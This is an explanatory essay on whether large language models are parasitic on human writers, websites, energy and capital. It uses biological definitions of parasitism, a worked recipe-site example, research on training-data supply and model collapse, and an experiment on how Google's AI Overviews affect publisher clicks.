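# Are large language models parasitic? Human-written text, host firms, energy, water and capital

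## What would make a language model a parasite?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Critics call the models parasitic, arguing that they live off text that other people wrote, electricity and water that whole regions share, and the capital of the firms that build and deploy them, while returning less than they take. Defenders reply that every major technology used resources heavily while it spread, and that the models' benefits make up for what they use.

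Much of that dispute depends on the meaning of "parasite", which neither side usually defines. Biologists have a definition, and it applies to software better than one might expect, once it is clear what a model takes in and who supplies it.

### How developers build and run a model

The first and largest stage is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text, much of it gathered by crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically. They split the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next, then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more probable. After trillions of corrections, the weights hold a good deal of grammar, fact and style,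 but mostly not the texts themselves.

Later stages of training use less text, selected more carefully. A middle stage often concentrates on material such as mathematics, code or long documents. Post-training then uses example answers, human ratings and problems whose solutions a computer can check to turn a text predictor into an assistant. For Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens in pretraining, 150 billion in the middle stage and 45 billion in post-training, which puts about 97% of the text in the first stage. SmolLM3, a smaller open model, had a larger middle stage, with 3.2 trillion tokens after 8 trillion in the first. Some developers also divide training differently. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes three phases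 within pretraining alone and records how many times each source was used. The volume of text is a poor guide to what a stage contributes, since gains in ability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news report on the international scientific review of that name.

Training a language model takes chips and power as well as text. The middle stage of training in *EngGPT2* (2026) used about 100 billion tokens and ran on 64 specialized processors for roughly a week.

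Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change. The model computes its reply to each request token by token in a data center, a building full of such processors, which draws electricity and in many cases evaporates water to keep the chips cool. Developers pay for a training run once per model, but they pay for inference every time someone asks a question. Some products also fetch web pages when a user asks a question and feed them to the model with it. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google shows with its search results, use web pages in this way. A website can therefore supply a model with training text and, after training, with source material for its answers on a continuing basis.

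### What biologists mean by the word

Biologists classify close relationships between species by which species gain and which lose. *Evolution of symbiosis with resource allocation from fecundity to survival* (Fukui, 2014) gives the standard definitions. In parasitism, one species benefits at the expense of the other, its host. In mutualism, both benefit. In commensalism, one benefits and the host neither gains nor loses.

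Head lice are parasites. They eat only human blood and make their hosts itch. The bacteria in an animal's gut are just as dependent on their host, since they can survive and reproduce only there, on food the host swallowed. But they improve the host's digestion and immunity, so biologists call them mutualists. Whether a dependent organism is a parasite depends on the balance of harm and benefit to the host, and most relationships involve some of each. *Evolution of parasitism and mutualism between filamentous phage M13 and Escherichia coli* defines a mutualist as a partner that helps the host more than it harms it, and a parasite as the reverse. Rózsa and Garay (2023) reviewed the textbook definitions in *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels* and found that they share this core idea. A parasite may bring side benefits, such as keeping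 out a worse infection, but its net effect on the host is negative by definition. Rózsa and Garay also describe a continuum from parasitism through commensalism to mutualism, along which a pair of species can move in either direction.

Biologists find out whether an organism helps or harms its host by comparing hosts that carry it with hosts that do not, as Garcia and Gerardo (2014) explain in *The symbiont side of symbiosis*. The hosts without the organism serve as the counterfactual, showing how the others would have fared without it. Garcia and Gerardo caution that the reverse experiment, growing the microbe without its host, can mislead because a laboratory dish is a poor substitute for seawater or soil. Anyone who compares a website's income today with its income three years ago and blames AI for the whole difference is also using the wrong baseline.

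The answer can also depend on who counts as the host, so any answer has to specify the host. Rózsa and Garay describe a hypothetical infection that halves both an animal's lifespan and its number of offspring. Healthy animals live two years and leave four young at the end; infected ones live one year and leave two. Starting from one founder, the healthy line numbers 1, 1, 4, 4 and 16 over five years, and the infected line 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Every infected individual does worse, but the infected line keeps up with the healthy one, so at the level of the line the infection looks like a harmless commensal. Individual writers might likewise suffer while the total supply of good writing holds up, or prosper while it shrinks.

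A mutually beneficial relationship can also become parasitic. Rachael Brown, a philosopher at the Australian National University (ANU), and Rob Brooks, an evolutionary biologist at UNSW Sydney, argued in a 2025 paper, *Smartphones: Parts of Our Minds? Or Parasites?*, that this has happened with phones. In their summary, which ScienceAlert republished, phones began as mutualists that helped people find their way and stay in touch. As people came to rely on phones, they write, some of the most popular apps began to serve app makers and advertisers better than users, who lost sleep and suffered weaker friendships and mood disorders. Headlines about the paper made a broader claim than Brown, who likens users and phones to hosts and parasites "at least some of the time" in a statement from ANU.

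Brown and Brooks's most useful idea is that a host can police a mutualism only if it can detect exploitation and respond to it, usually by withdrawing. On the Great Barrier Reef, small fish called cleaner wrasse eat dead skin and parasites off bigger fish, but occasionally cheat by nipping them. The bigger fish then chases the cheat off or stops coming. Brown and Brooks think phone users are badly placed to do either, because the apps' designers do not advertise what they are doing and because banks and governments have moved their services onto the phone. Brown has not reached the same conclusion about generative AI. In ANU's *Is your smartphone helping you think or thinking for you*, she finds it hard to know whether such tools make people dumber or free their minds for other tasks.

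Strictly speaking, none of this vocabulary fits software. Rózsa and Garay require two species in lasting bodily contact, and they expressly exclude the exploitation of some people by others. This objection is weaker than it seems, because biologists borrowed the word from descriptions of people. Barrett, Raffel and Fischer (2025), in *‘Biologically Degenerate, Ecologically Marginal’*, trace it to the Greek *parasitos*, a temple assistant who received free meals in return for duties at festivals. Comic playwrights turned the figure into a flatterer who sponged off the rich, and for over 2,000 years the word referred only to people. It was still contemptuous when scientists adopted it in the seventeenth century, and Barrett and colleagues argue that this contempt probably biased ecology for a long time afterwards. This history is a reason to be wary of the insult, though the biologists' arithmetic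 is still worth using.

### Who makes the charge, and how

The fullest recent case for calling generative AI a parasite is a French essay by Kévin Carillon, *L’intelligence artificielle générative est un gigantesque parasite* ("Generative artificial intelligence is a gigantic parasite"), which the magazine *Frustration* published in October 2026. Carillon, a researcher in information and communication sciences, starts from the philosopher Michel Serres's book *Le Parasite* (1980). In French, *parasite* can mean an organism that lives at another's expense, an uninvited dinner guest, or static on a telephone line. Serres treated the three as aspects of a single relation, in which the parasite inserts itself into an existing exchange, profits from resources it did not produce, and disturbs the exchange in doing so.

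Carillon finds all of this in the AI industry. Firms appropriated huge quantities of other people's material, trained models on it, and now sell systems that may upend the activities the material came from. He contrasts this with the European Commission's talk of falling behind in a technological race, which he thinks obscures who profits and at whose expense. But Serres defines parasitism more loosely than biologists do. Insertion and appropriation establish dependence, but disturbance isn't necessarily harm, since a newcomer can disturb an exchange and leave everyone in it richer. A language model therefore meets Serres's definition almost from the outset, but Carillon still has to show that the hosts end up poorer for it to meet the biologists' definition.

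*Digital Parasite*, an essay published in November 2026 by the British clinical research company Niche Science & Technology, is more guarded. It calls the comparison "a metaphor, not a biological classification" and defines parasitism by its consequences, whatever the character of the parties. It argues that AI depends on human knowledge, energy and infrastructure, and that its benefits arrive at once while its harms are spread thinly and may be hard to reverse. The thin spread is important because if a thousand people each lose a little and one firm gains a lot, few of the thousand will notice, and the detection that Brown and Brooks consider essential fails.

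Publishers make a narrower charge, against Google's search summaries. For years Google copied their pages into its index and sent them readers, and the publishers earned advertising revenue from those readers. The bargain was unequal, but both sides gained. An AI Overview answers the question on the results page, so readers have less reason to click, while the publisher's costs stay the same. Neely (2026), in *Who pays to maintain the knowledge AI draws on?*, cites a Berlin guide for immigrants whose owner says the summaries reduced its traffic by 75%. This charge fits the biology better than the other versions in circulation because it involves a host, harm to that host and an earlier mutualism that went wrong.

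*Revisiting the 'Research Parasite' Debate in the Age of AI*, a 2024 opinion piece in Undark, identified the weakness of the broader complaints. They make the banal observation that AI uses people's data, but whether that use is parasitic is a separate question and the one worth worrying about.

### A parasite in a simulation

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, tried to answer a version of that question with mathematics. Their host is the individual user, and the two parties exchange information rather than money or text. They start from a plausible vicious circle in which people ask a chatbot because it takes less effort than working something out from their surroundings. With less practice, they find working things out harder, so they ask more. Meanwhile, the chatbot gains information about the user and, through the user, about the world.

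Hu-Bolz and Stovold turn this into a stochastic game, a model in which players act in rounds and chance partly decides what happens next. The user, the machine and the environment each have a state of 0 or 1. A user in state 1 knows the task well, a machine in state 1 runs on a strong model, and an environment in state 1 is complex. The chance that a player is in state 1 in the next round depends on a weighted sum of the current states and actions, with weights chosen by the researchers. The simulated user learns by trial and error which prompts work best. Over 50 runs, the researchers measure how unpredictable each party is (entropy), how much one party's state reveals about the other's (mutual information), and how much one party's past helps predict the other's future (transfer entropy).

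With one set of weights, Hu-Bolz and Stovold get what they call a machine parasite. User and machine track each other closely at first, then diverge. The machine becomes steadily more predictable while the user stays as varied as before, and almost all the influence runs from user to machine. They interpret this imbalance as parasitic behavior.

Their interpretation of this run as parasitism goes beyond its results. They set the machine's influence on the user to 0.1, a very low value, so the finding that the user learns almost nothing from the machine is close to an assumption. Learning nothing also doesn't mean the user has lost anything. In the simulation, the user keeps a high level of information while the machine benefits, which looks more like commensalism by the textbook definitions. It would be parasitism if the user became less able to manage without the machine. They describe that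 loss at the outset, but the quantities they report for this run don't include it.

A simulation of this kind can show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a lopsided relationship, and it can help experimenters decide what to measure. It cannot show whether, or how often, real users are in such a relationship. Hu-Bolz and Stovold say they have not yet calibrated the model with real-world data and plan user studies to do so.

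### A test, with a worked example

The biologists' definition, adapted to firms and people, gives a test with three conditions. A language model is parasitic on a host when all of them hold:

- **Dependence.** The model needs what the host supplies. Without the host's text, power or money it would get worse or stop.
- **Unpaid cost.** The host bears a cost for which nobody pays it.
- **Net loss.** Counting everything the host gets back, it is worse off than in the counterfactual, that is, than it would have been without the model.

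Dependence on its own proves very little. Bakers depend on millers, and pay them.

Suppose a woman runs a recipe site that earned $40,000 from advertising last year. (All the numbers are invented.) This year search summaries draw on her recipes and she earns $26,000. Readers were already leaving for cooking videos, and without language models she would have earned $36,000, so the models account for $10,000 of the $14,000 drop. She also uses a writing tool built on a language model. It saves her 150 hours a year, which she values at $30 an hour, and the subscription costs $240, so she gains $4,260. The table compares her position with what it would have been without language models, and includes two variations.

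| Case | Lost advertising | Gain from the tool | License fee | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool saves 150 hours | −$10,000 | +$4,260 | $0 | −$5,740 |
| Tool saves 400 hours | −$10,000 | +$11,760 | $0 | +$1,760 |
| Tool saves 150 hours, and Google pays for her recipes | −$10,000 | +$4,260 | +$6,000 | +$260 |

Only the top row describes parasitism. In the middle row, nobody compensates her for the lost advertising, and she has some reason to feel aggrieved, but language models have still left her better off. This result depends on the choice of counterfactual. If she had compared this year with last year and attributed the full $14,000 to AI, the middle row would have come out at −$2,240, and she would have mistaken mutualism for parasitism.

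The result also depends on what we remove from the imagined world. If we remove all language models, the calculation has to include both the summaries and the writing tool. If we want to judge only Google's summaries, we would leave out the writing tool, which another company sells, and the person in the example would be $10,000 worse off in the top two rows. Neither calculation is wrong, but they answer different questions, and people who argue about AI and publishing often shift from one to the other.

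### Losses that are not parasitism

An external cost falls on people who take no part in a transaction and are not compensated for it. If a utility builds a power line for a data center and spreads the expense over every household's bill, a family that has never used a chatbot helps pay for other people's use of one. A charge of parasitism would naturally start from costs like this.

The recipe writer's $240 subscription is different because she pays it willingly, gets something for it and can cancel. If the tool turns out to be useless, she has made a bad purchase. But a buyer isn't really willing if she cannot see what she gives up to use a product, or can no longer work without it. Brown and Brooks ascribe this position to phone users, and a monthly payment from someone in it is little evidence that she gains.

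Competition is harder to distinguish from parasitism. Suppose a rival cook opens a site with better recipes and takes $10,000 of her advertising income. She is worse off than if he had not opened it, and nobody compensates her. Economists generally distinguish such losses from true external costs because they pass through the market. Her lost income goes to the rival, and readers get better recipes. The rival also fails the dependence condition, because his site would carry on and probably grow if hers closed.

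An AI Overview uses her recipes to compete with her. If her pages had never existed, the summary would probably be just as good, since hundreds of other people have explained how to poach an egg. Without any recipe sites, it would be far worse or wouldn't exist. The summary therefore depends on the sites as a group, while individual owners lose the income, much as Rózsa and Garay's infection looks different in the animal and in the family line. Because the summary doesn't depend on her site alone, she has almost no power to police the arrangement. A reef fish can punish a cheating wrasse by swimming away, but if one recipe site withdraws its pages, the summary survives and the readers do not come back.

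### Who is supposed to be the parasite?

A language model does not need food or own money, so strictly it cannot gain anything. Brown and Brooks face the same difficulty with phones and look to the companies behind them. In a passage that Downes (2025) quotes, they argue that what a phone does depends partly on what its maker and app suppliers want. Any gain from a language model must likewise go to somebody else, whether developers, their suppliers and investors, or users.

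Critics treat AI firms as parasites on writers when they discuss text, but as hosts when they discuss capital, because the firms are drained by models that cost more than they earn. These complaints do not necessarily contradict each other, since a parasite can have parasites of its own, and a firm can take writers' work for nothing and still lose money. But parasitism requires someone to gain. If the firms earn more than they spend, they clearly benefit from the unpaid text, and the complaint about capital mostly fails. If they spend more than they earn, the value of that text has gone elsewhere, perhaps to users who pay less than their answers cost to produce, or to the companies that sell the chips. Most investors also provide their money by choice, knowing they may lose it, whereas writers did not agree to have crawlers copy their pages.

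## How far do models still depend on human-written text?

Developers could not have built today's models without human writing, so the models initially met the test's first condition, dependence. It is harder to say whether models need people to keep writing, because developers have copies of much of the public web and can generate as much more text as they are willing to pay for.

### What goes into training

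Developers once listed their training sources fairly openly. *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) collects these lists. Meta trained its first Llama model on web pages from Common Crawl, a free public archive, along with books, scientific preprints, Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For Llama 4, Meta mentioned only public data, licensed data and information from its own products. OpenAI named its sources for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4. For gpt-oss, its downloadable model, OpenAI describes a text-only dataset with trillions of tokens.

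Tramel, who works on synthetic data at the chipmaker Nvidia, estimates that about 15 trillion tokens of web text remain after filtering (*Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, a 2026 lecture for students at Berkeley). By the same rough estimates, forums such as Reddit could license another 1 to 2 trillion, and publishers of news, books and research at most 1 trillion. Developers add to this supply with synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten. It makes up 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia training set, and about 40% of the training text for Microsoft's Phi-4. Nvidia has also assembled 340 billion tokens of synthetic computer code.

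Developers also pay people to write for them. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), by Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early case in which hired writers composed thousands of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Developers have since hired programmers, doctors, lawyers and mathematicians to write harder tasks with reference answers or marking schemes, though they publish little about how much of this material they buy. It is a tiny share of the training tokens, but nobody would have written it otherwise. Its writers, unlike those of crawled text, agreed to supply it for a fee, so it increases a model's dependence on people without leaving them uncompensated.

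### Has the supply run out?

The best-known forecast comes from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence range from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate counts text more than once where training on it again would still improve a model. The researchers expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

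The date when the stock would run out depended heavily on how developers train. Small models cost less to run, so a developer who expects many users may "overtrain" one, using far more text than the cheapest training run for the same ability would need. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of 5, but only until 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100.

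An earlier version of the forecast, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. Villalobos and colleagues moved the date later after two findings. Carefully filtered web pages trained models better than curated books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five. Models could also train on the same text several times with little harm, which multiplied it again by two to five. The size of the stock therefore depends partly on how developers filter and reuse text. Elon Musk nevertheless claimed that human training data had run out in 2024 (Fortune, 2025).

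The forecast period has begun, but outsiders can't tell whether the leading firms have reached the limit, because most developers stopped describing their training data after 2023. The openly documented models in Tramel's lecture used at most about 40 trillion tokens, well below the estimate of 300 trillion but more than twice what he thinks the web yields after filtering. Both estimates can be right, because they rest on different standards for usable text. A developer who wants only the best pages has probably run out already, but plenty of ordinary pages remain. Tramel also warns that training repeatedly on the same text helps less than it did. Most leading models now send each token through only part of their network, and their performance begins to suffer after about two passes over the same text, compared with about four for older designs.

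The predictions of OpenAI's models have been improving faster, which suggests that a shortage of text is not holding them back. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's figures for log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to these figures and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still improves models.

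OpenAI's results are weaker evidence about prose, because the company measured prediction on its own code. Code is the easiest kind of text to synthesize well, since a machine can run it and discard whatever fails. The curve for novels or local news might look quite different.

Part of the improvement may come from better use of text that already exists. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training sets and published model recipes, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were small and the tests fairly easy, but at this scale developers gained more from broader crawls and better filtering than from redesigning their models.

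### What happens when models train on their own output

Synthetic text might relieve a shortage of human-written text, but the standard objection is model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy when models train repeatedly on the output of earlier models. The same mechanism appears even in a model with only two parameters.

Suppose a program describes people's heights by a bell curve with a variance of 100, where variance is the typical squared distance from the average. The program draws 100 heights at random from the curve, discards the curve, fits a new one to the draws, and repeats. The true average is discarded with the old curve, so the program measures distances from the average of its draws. That average is always in the middle of the draws, so the distances come out slightly too small. With n draws, the variance shrinks on average by the factor (n − 1)/n, which *Model Collapse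 Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives for the first fit. With 100 draws the factor is 0.99, so the expected variance is 99 after one round, 90.4 after ten and 36.6 after a hundred. After 500 rounds it is below 1, and the curve describes a population in which everyone is nearly the same height.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100, a standard statistical correction, keeps the expected variance at exactly 100, but Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the curve still collapses. Random errors multiply from round to round, so a 10% overestimate followed by a 10% underestimate leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 of the original. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while large increases in a few keep the average up. In 25 simulated runs with 100 draws a round, the spread always shrank toward zero. Ott's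 master's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens earlier results about averages by proving convergence in almost every individual run.

Words disappear in a similar way. If a word doesn't occur in one round's output, the next model gives it a probability of zero and it can never return. Suresh and colleagues found that a word's survival depends on how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred ten times has at least a 63% chance of surviving ten rounds, and one that occurred a hundred times is almost certain to survive. Common words therefore last a very long time, and what gets lost is whatever only a few people wrote down.

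*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes further sources of error in real language models. A network may be unable to represent the true pattern exactly, and training may not find the best approximation the network can represent. Users and developers also often set models to favor likely words, which leaves fewer rare expressions in the output used to train the next model.

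### Keeping the old text

In all these examples, the program discards its old data every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with adding each round's output to all the earlier data. In simple statistical models, the error grew steadily when the old data was discarded but stayed below a fixed limit when it was kept.

The ceiling on the error follows from a short sum. Suppose a program estimates an average, and each new batch of data brings one unit of squared error. If the program discards its old data, the squared error reaches 100 units after 100 rounds. If it keeps everything, the tenth batch is a tenth of the pool and moves the estimate by a tenth of the batch's error, which adds a hundredth of a unit of squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645.

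| Rounds of training | Error if old data are discarded | Error if old data are kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows without end | 1.645 |

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) showed that the same ceiling holds across a large family of statistical models. By the hundredth round, real data make up only 1% of the pool, but the error is less than two-thirds higher than with real data alone.

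Developers do keep their old text. Vu and colleagues found sources recurring across successive versions of GPT and Phi, and no sensible firm would delete its archive of human writing. Catastrophic collapse is therefore unlikely in commercial models. Writers also have little power to withdraw, since a writer who stops publishing today removes nothing from an archive made in 2023. But keeping old text only preserves what a model could already learn from it, so a model can't learn about the events of 2027 from that archive.

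### How much new human text is enough?

Turgeman and Tirer studied a more realistic case, in which every new batch mixes real and generated data and the developer cannot tell them apart. For their bell curves, any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the estimate to the truth. Even a shrinking share works if it shrinks slowly enough. When less than half of each batch is generated, their estimate of the average improves at the same rate as with real data alone. Above one half, it improves more slowly, and the slowdown grows without limit as the generated share approaches 100%.

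Other theorists are more pessimistic. Xie and Hu cite findings that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that larger models can make it worse. Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, conclude that preventing collapse takes a higher share of human data than earlier work implied, because the older mathematics understated how far apart two sets of word probabilities can be. Ignoring constants, their formula requires about 3 trillion human tokens for every synthetic one to guarantee that a model choosing among 100,000 words won't collapse. No developer comes near that ratio, but the condition is only a sufficient one, so a model that doesn't meet it may still avoid collapse.

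Experiments with actual language models give more usable numbers. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion weights on different mixtures of text. The mixtures drew on ordinary web text, web text that another model had rephrased in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and "textbooks" that a model had composed from keywords and outlines.

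Models trained no faster on rephrased text alone than on web text. When the training budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text predicted text as accurately as those trained on web text alone, and got there five to ten times faster. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text, as did a mixture with two-thirds textbooks. Kang and colleagues link this pattern to theories of collapse. Their comparison probably overstates the benefit of rephrasing, because the web text was unfiltered and a model that rewrites a messy page also cleans it. They also tested only one round of training on synthetic text, so the results don't show what happens after ten rounds.

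Rephrasing works because people have already supplied the content. Tramel's example is a sentence saying that California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The model changes the wording and keeps the place, year and quantities. A developer gets more training out of the sentence, but people still had to measure the electricity and publish the total. Tramel calls synthetic data "a multiplier on real data", at least for now.

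Models can also learn from one another's output. Vu and colleagues trained one small model on science questions and another on grade-school mathematics, then retrained both for 15 rounds on mixtures of their original data and their pooled output. When half the data was original and half was generated, the science model's error on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and it stayed about as good at science. With generated data alone, the mathematics model got markedly worse at mathematics, and its error rose from 1.2 to 1.9.

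A drawback of the half-and-half mixture was that it made the two models' answers to science prompts more alike. Their similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88, on a scale where 1 means identical, but fell to 0.70 when each model trained only on its original data. The laboratory experiment used small models, but it shows how each developer's output could improve a rival's model while making the two harder to tell apart.

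### How much of the web do machines write?

Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* estimates how much of the text that crawlers now collect is AI-written. Pew ran nearly half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl through a program that looks for patterns typical of AI text. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over one-third. In the 2026 samples, the rate for .com sites was about twice that for .org sites and ten times that for .edu and .gov sites.

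A crawl of recent pages therefore falls below the one-half mark in Turgeman and Tirer's model, though the comparison is loose because Pew counted pages and developers measure training data in tokens. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it probably mislabels about one human-written page in a hundred. These errors hardly matter for a figure of 10%, but they could account for much of the 1% on .edu and .gov sites. The 2021 pages can't be used to estimate how many machine-written pages the detector misses.

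Pew's category also includes pages that a person wrote and a model substantially edited. An engineer who discovers a fault and has a chatbot edit the report has still supplied new information. Such a page may be more useful for training than a human-written page that repeats what many others say.

### Training on tasks that a machine can check

Some training now needs almost no human prose. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem and a program grades the result. The program might run the model's code against tests, compare its numerical answer with the correct one, or verify a formal proof.

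Suppose a model writes eight solutions to a programming task and two pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25. One common training method makes the choices in the two passing solutions more likely, in proportion to their lead of 0.75 over the average, and makes the choices in the other six less likely. Nobody has to write an example solution. The model trains on its own output, but unlike in the loop that causes collapse, the tests add information from outside the model in every round.

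Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures of ability, and credits reasoning models. Developers train these models largely in this way to work through a problem before answering. In the example, if all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model therefore has to succeed occasionally before training can make it succeed often, and that initial ability comes mostly from pretraining. Tramel cites research suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly amplifies patterns already present, so pretraining limits what it can achieve. In another experiment he describes, a model scored 32% on a coding test after reinforcement learning when its pretraining included reasoning examples, compared with 13% without them.

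Developers can also run short of varied tasks and settings. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to use tools and compared three ways of enlarging the training set. By the curves they fitted for mathematics and code, 32 times as many attempts at the same tasks removed about a third of the avoidable error. Using 32 times as many different tasks removed about 60%, and using 32 times as many environments (sets of tools and rules) removed about three-quarters. In areas such as software repair, the biggest gains came from adding new code repositories, apps and websites.

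Programs can generate tasks almost without end, but people built most of the repositories and websites worth practicing on. A study by He and colleagues also found that training began to collapse at about 9 synthetic environments per real environment, 3.4 synthetic tasks per real task, and 1.4 synthetic attempts per real attempt. They explain these differences by how firmly each kind of data is tied to something outside the model.

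### Do models only recombine what people wrote?

The mathematics of late 2026 refutes the claim that a model cannot reach an important truth that nobody had already found. That claim is the strict version of a common argument for total dependence, which holds that models can only rearrange human writing. In a loose sense, every mathematician also only rearranges human writing, since any proof puts known definitions and steps into a new order.

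In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little space a needle needs to turn around, in every dimension, whereas human mathematicians had proved it only up to three dimensions.

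A stronger example came in November. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* describes a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n to the power 2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected the power to be 2, so a system that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training text would have been wrong. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that in December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

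For all three results, mathematicians had posed the questions, defined the terms and developed the surrounding theory over decades. Computers checked at least the central results in Lean, a language for formal proofs. People designed Lean and built its large library of known theorems.

Other projects used human help more directly. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory, as Radar Digital reported in December. AI-assisted searches also raised the record "rank" of an elliptic curve, a measure of how many rational solutions it has, from at least 29 to at least 32. Those searches relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*.

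OpenAI's Pachocki also writes that the industry's many methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. The company dates its groundbreaking mathematical results to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, according to overfeed.news. Pachocki's view is one firm's interpretation, and log-perplexity does not measure how much of the training text people wrote.

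Mathematics is also unusually well suited to a system that has stopped receiving new human text, because old theorems remain true and a computer can check new ones. A proof checker can't establish that a ferry stopped running last month or that a new drug makes patients dizzy, so someone has to notice such facts and write them down.

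## Do models reduce readership and writing at their sources?

People who write facts down for others usually get something in return, such as advertising income, donations, a reputation or readers. Language models could reduce that return by answering readers before they reach the source. They could also give people fewer questions to write answers to, since someone who can ask a chatbot has less reason to post a question in public. Websites also pay to serve pages to the crawlers that collect text for the models, without gaining readers. Some of these losses may be ordinary competition, while others are external costs.

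### An experiment with Google's search page

The best evidence about readers comes from a randomized experiment. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their desktop browser. Participants installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026, which randomly assigned them to three groups. For 396 people, it left Google's results unchanged. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or were unsure, so hardly anyone in those groups can have changed their behavior to suit the researchers.

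Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. The extension recorded when it hid an Overview, so Agarwal and Sen could compare searches for which Google had produced one in both groups. In the table, an outside click is a click from the results page to another website, excluding ads.

| Type of search | Outside clicks per search, usual page | Outside clicks per search, Overviews hidden | Searches with no outside click, usual page | Searches with no outside click, Overviews hidden |
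|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google produced an Overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | 72% | 54% |
| Google produced no Overview | 0.63 | 0.66 | 50% | 47% |
| All searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 60% | 50% |

The best-known result is a 38% fall in outside clicks, from 0.61 to 0.38 per search, among searches for which Google produced an Overview. The share of these searches with no outside click rose by a third, from 54% to 72%. In a later version of the analysis, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8% and the rise in the share of searches without a click at 34.5%.

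Neither figure measures the share of traffic that websites have lost. Over all searches, clicks fell by 19%, from 0.64 to 0.52. Part of that drop is probably chance, because it comes from searches with no Overview, where the extension changed nothing. Without that part, the loss is about 16%. A site that gets half its visitors from Google would lose 8% or 9% of its total, if its pages are typical.

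Nearly the whole effect came from searches with the Overview at the top of the page, where people made 0.32 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.60 when it was hidden. The highest-ranked ordinary result lost the most, falling from 0.23 clicks per search to 0.12 when an Overview sat above it. When the Overview sat lower down, hiding it made no difference. This comparison can't prove that moving Overviews down would restore the clicks, because Google chooses their position and may reserve the top for questions that a summary answers well.

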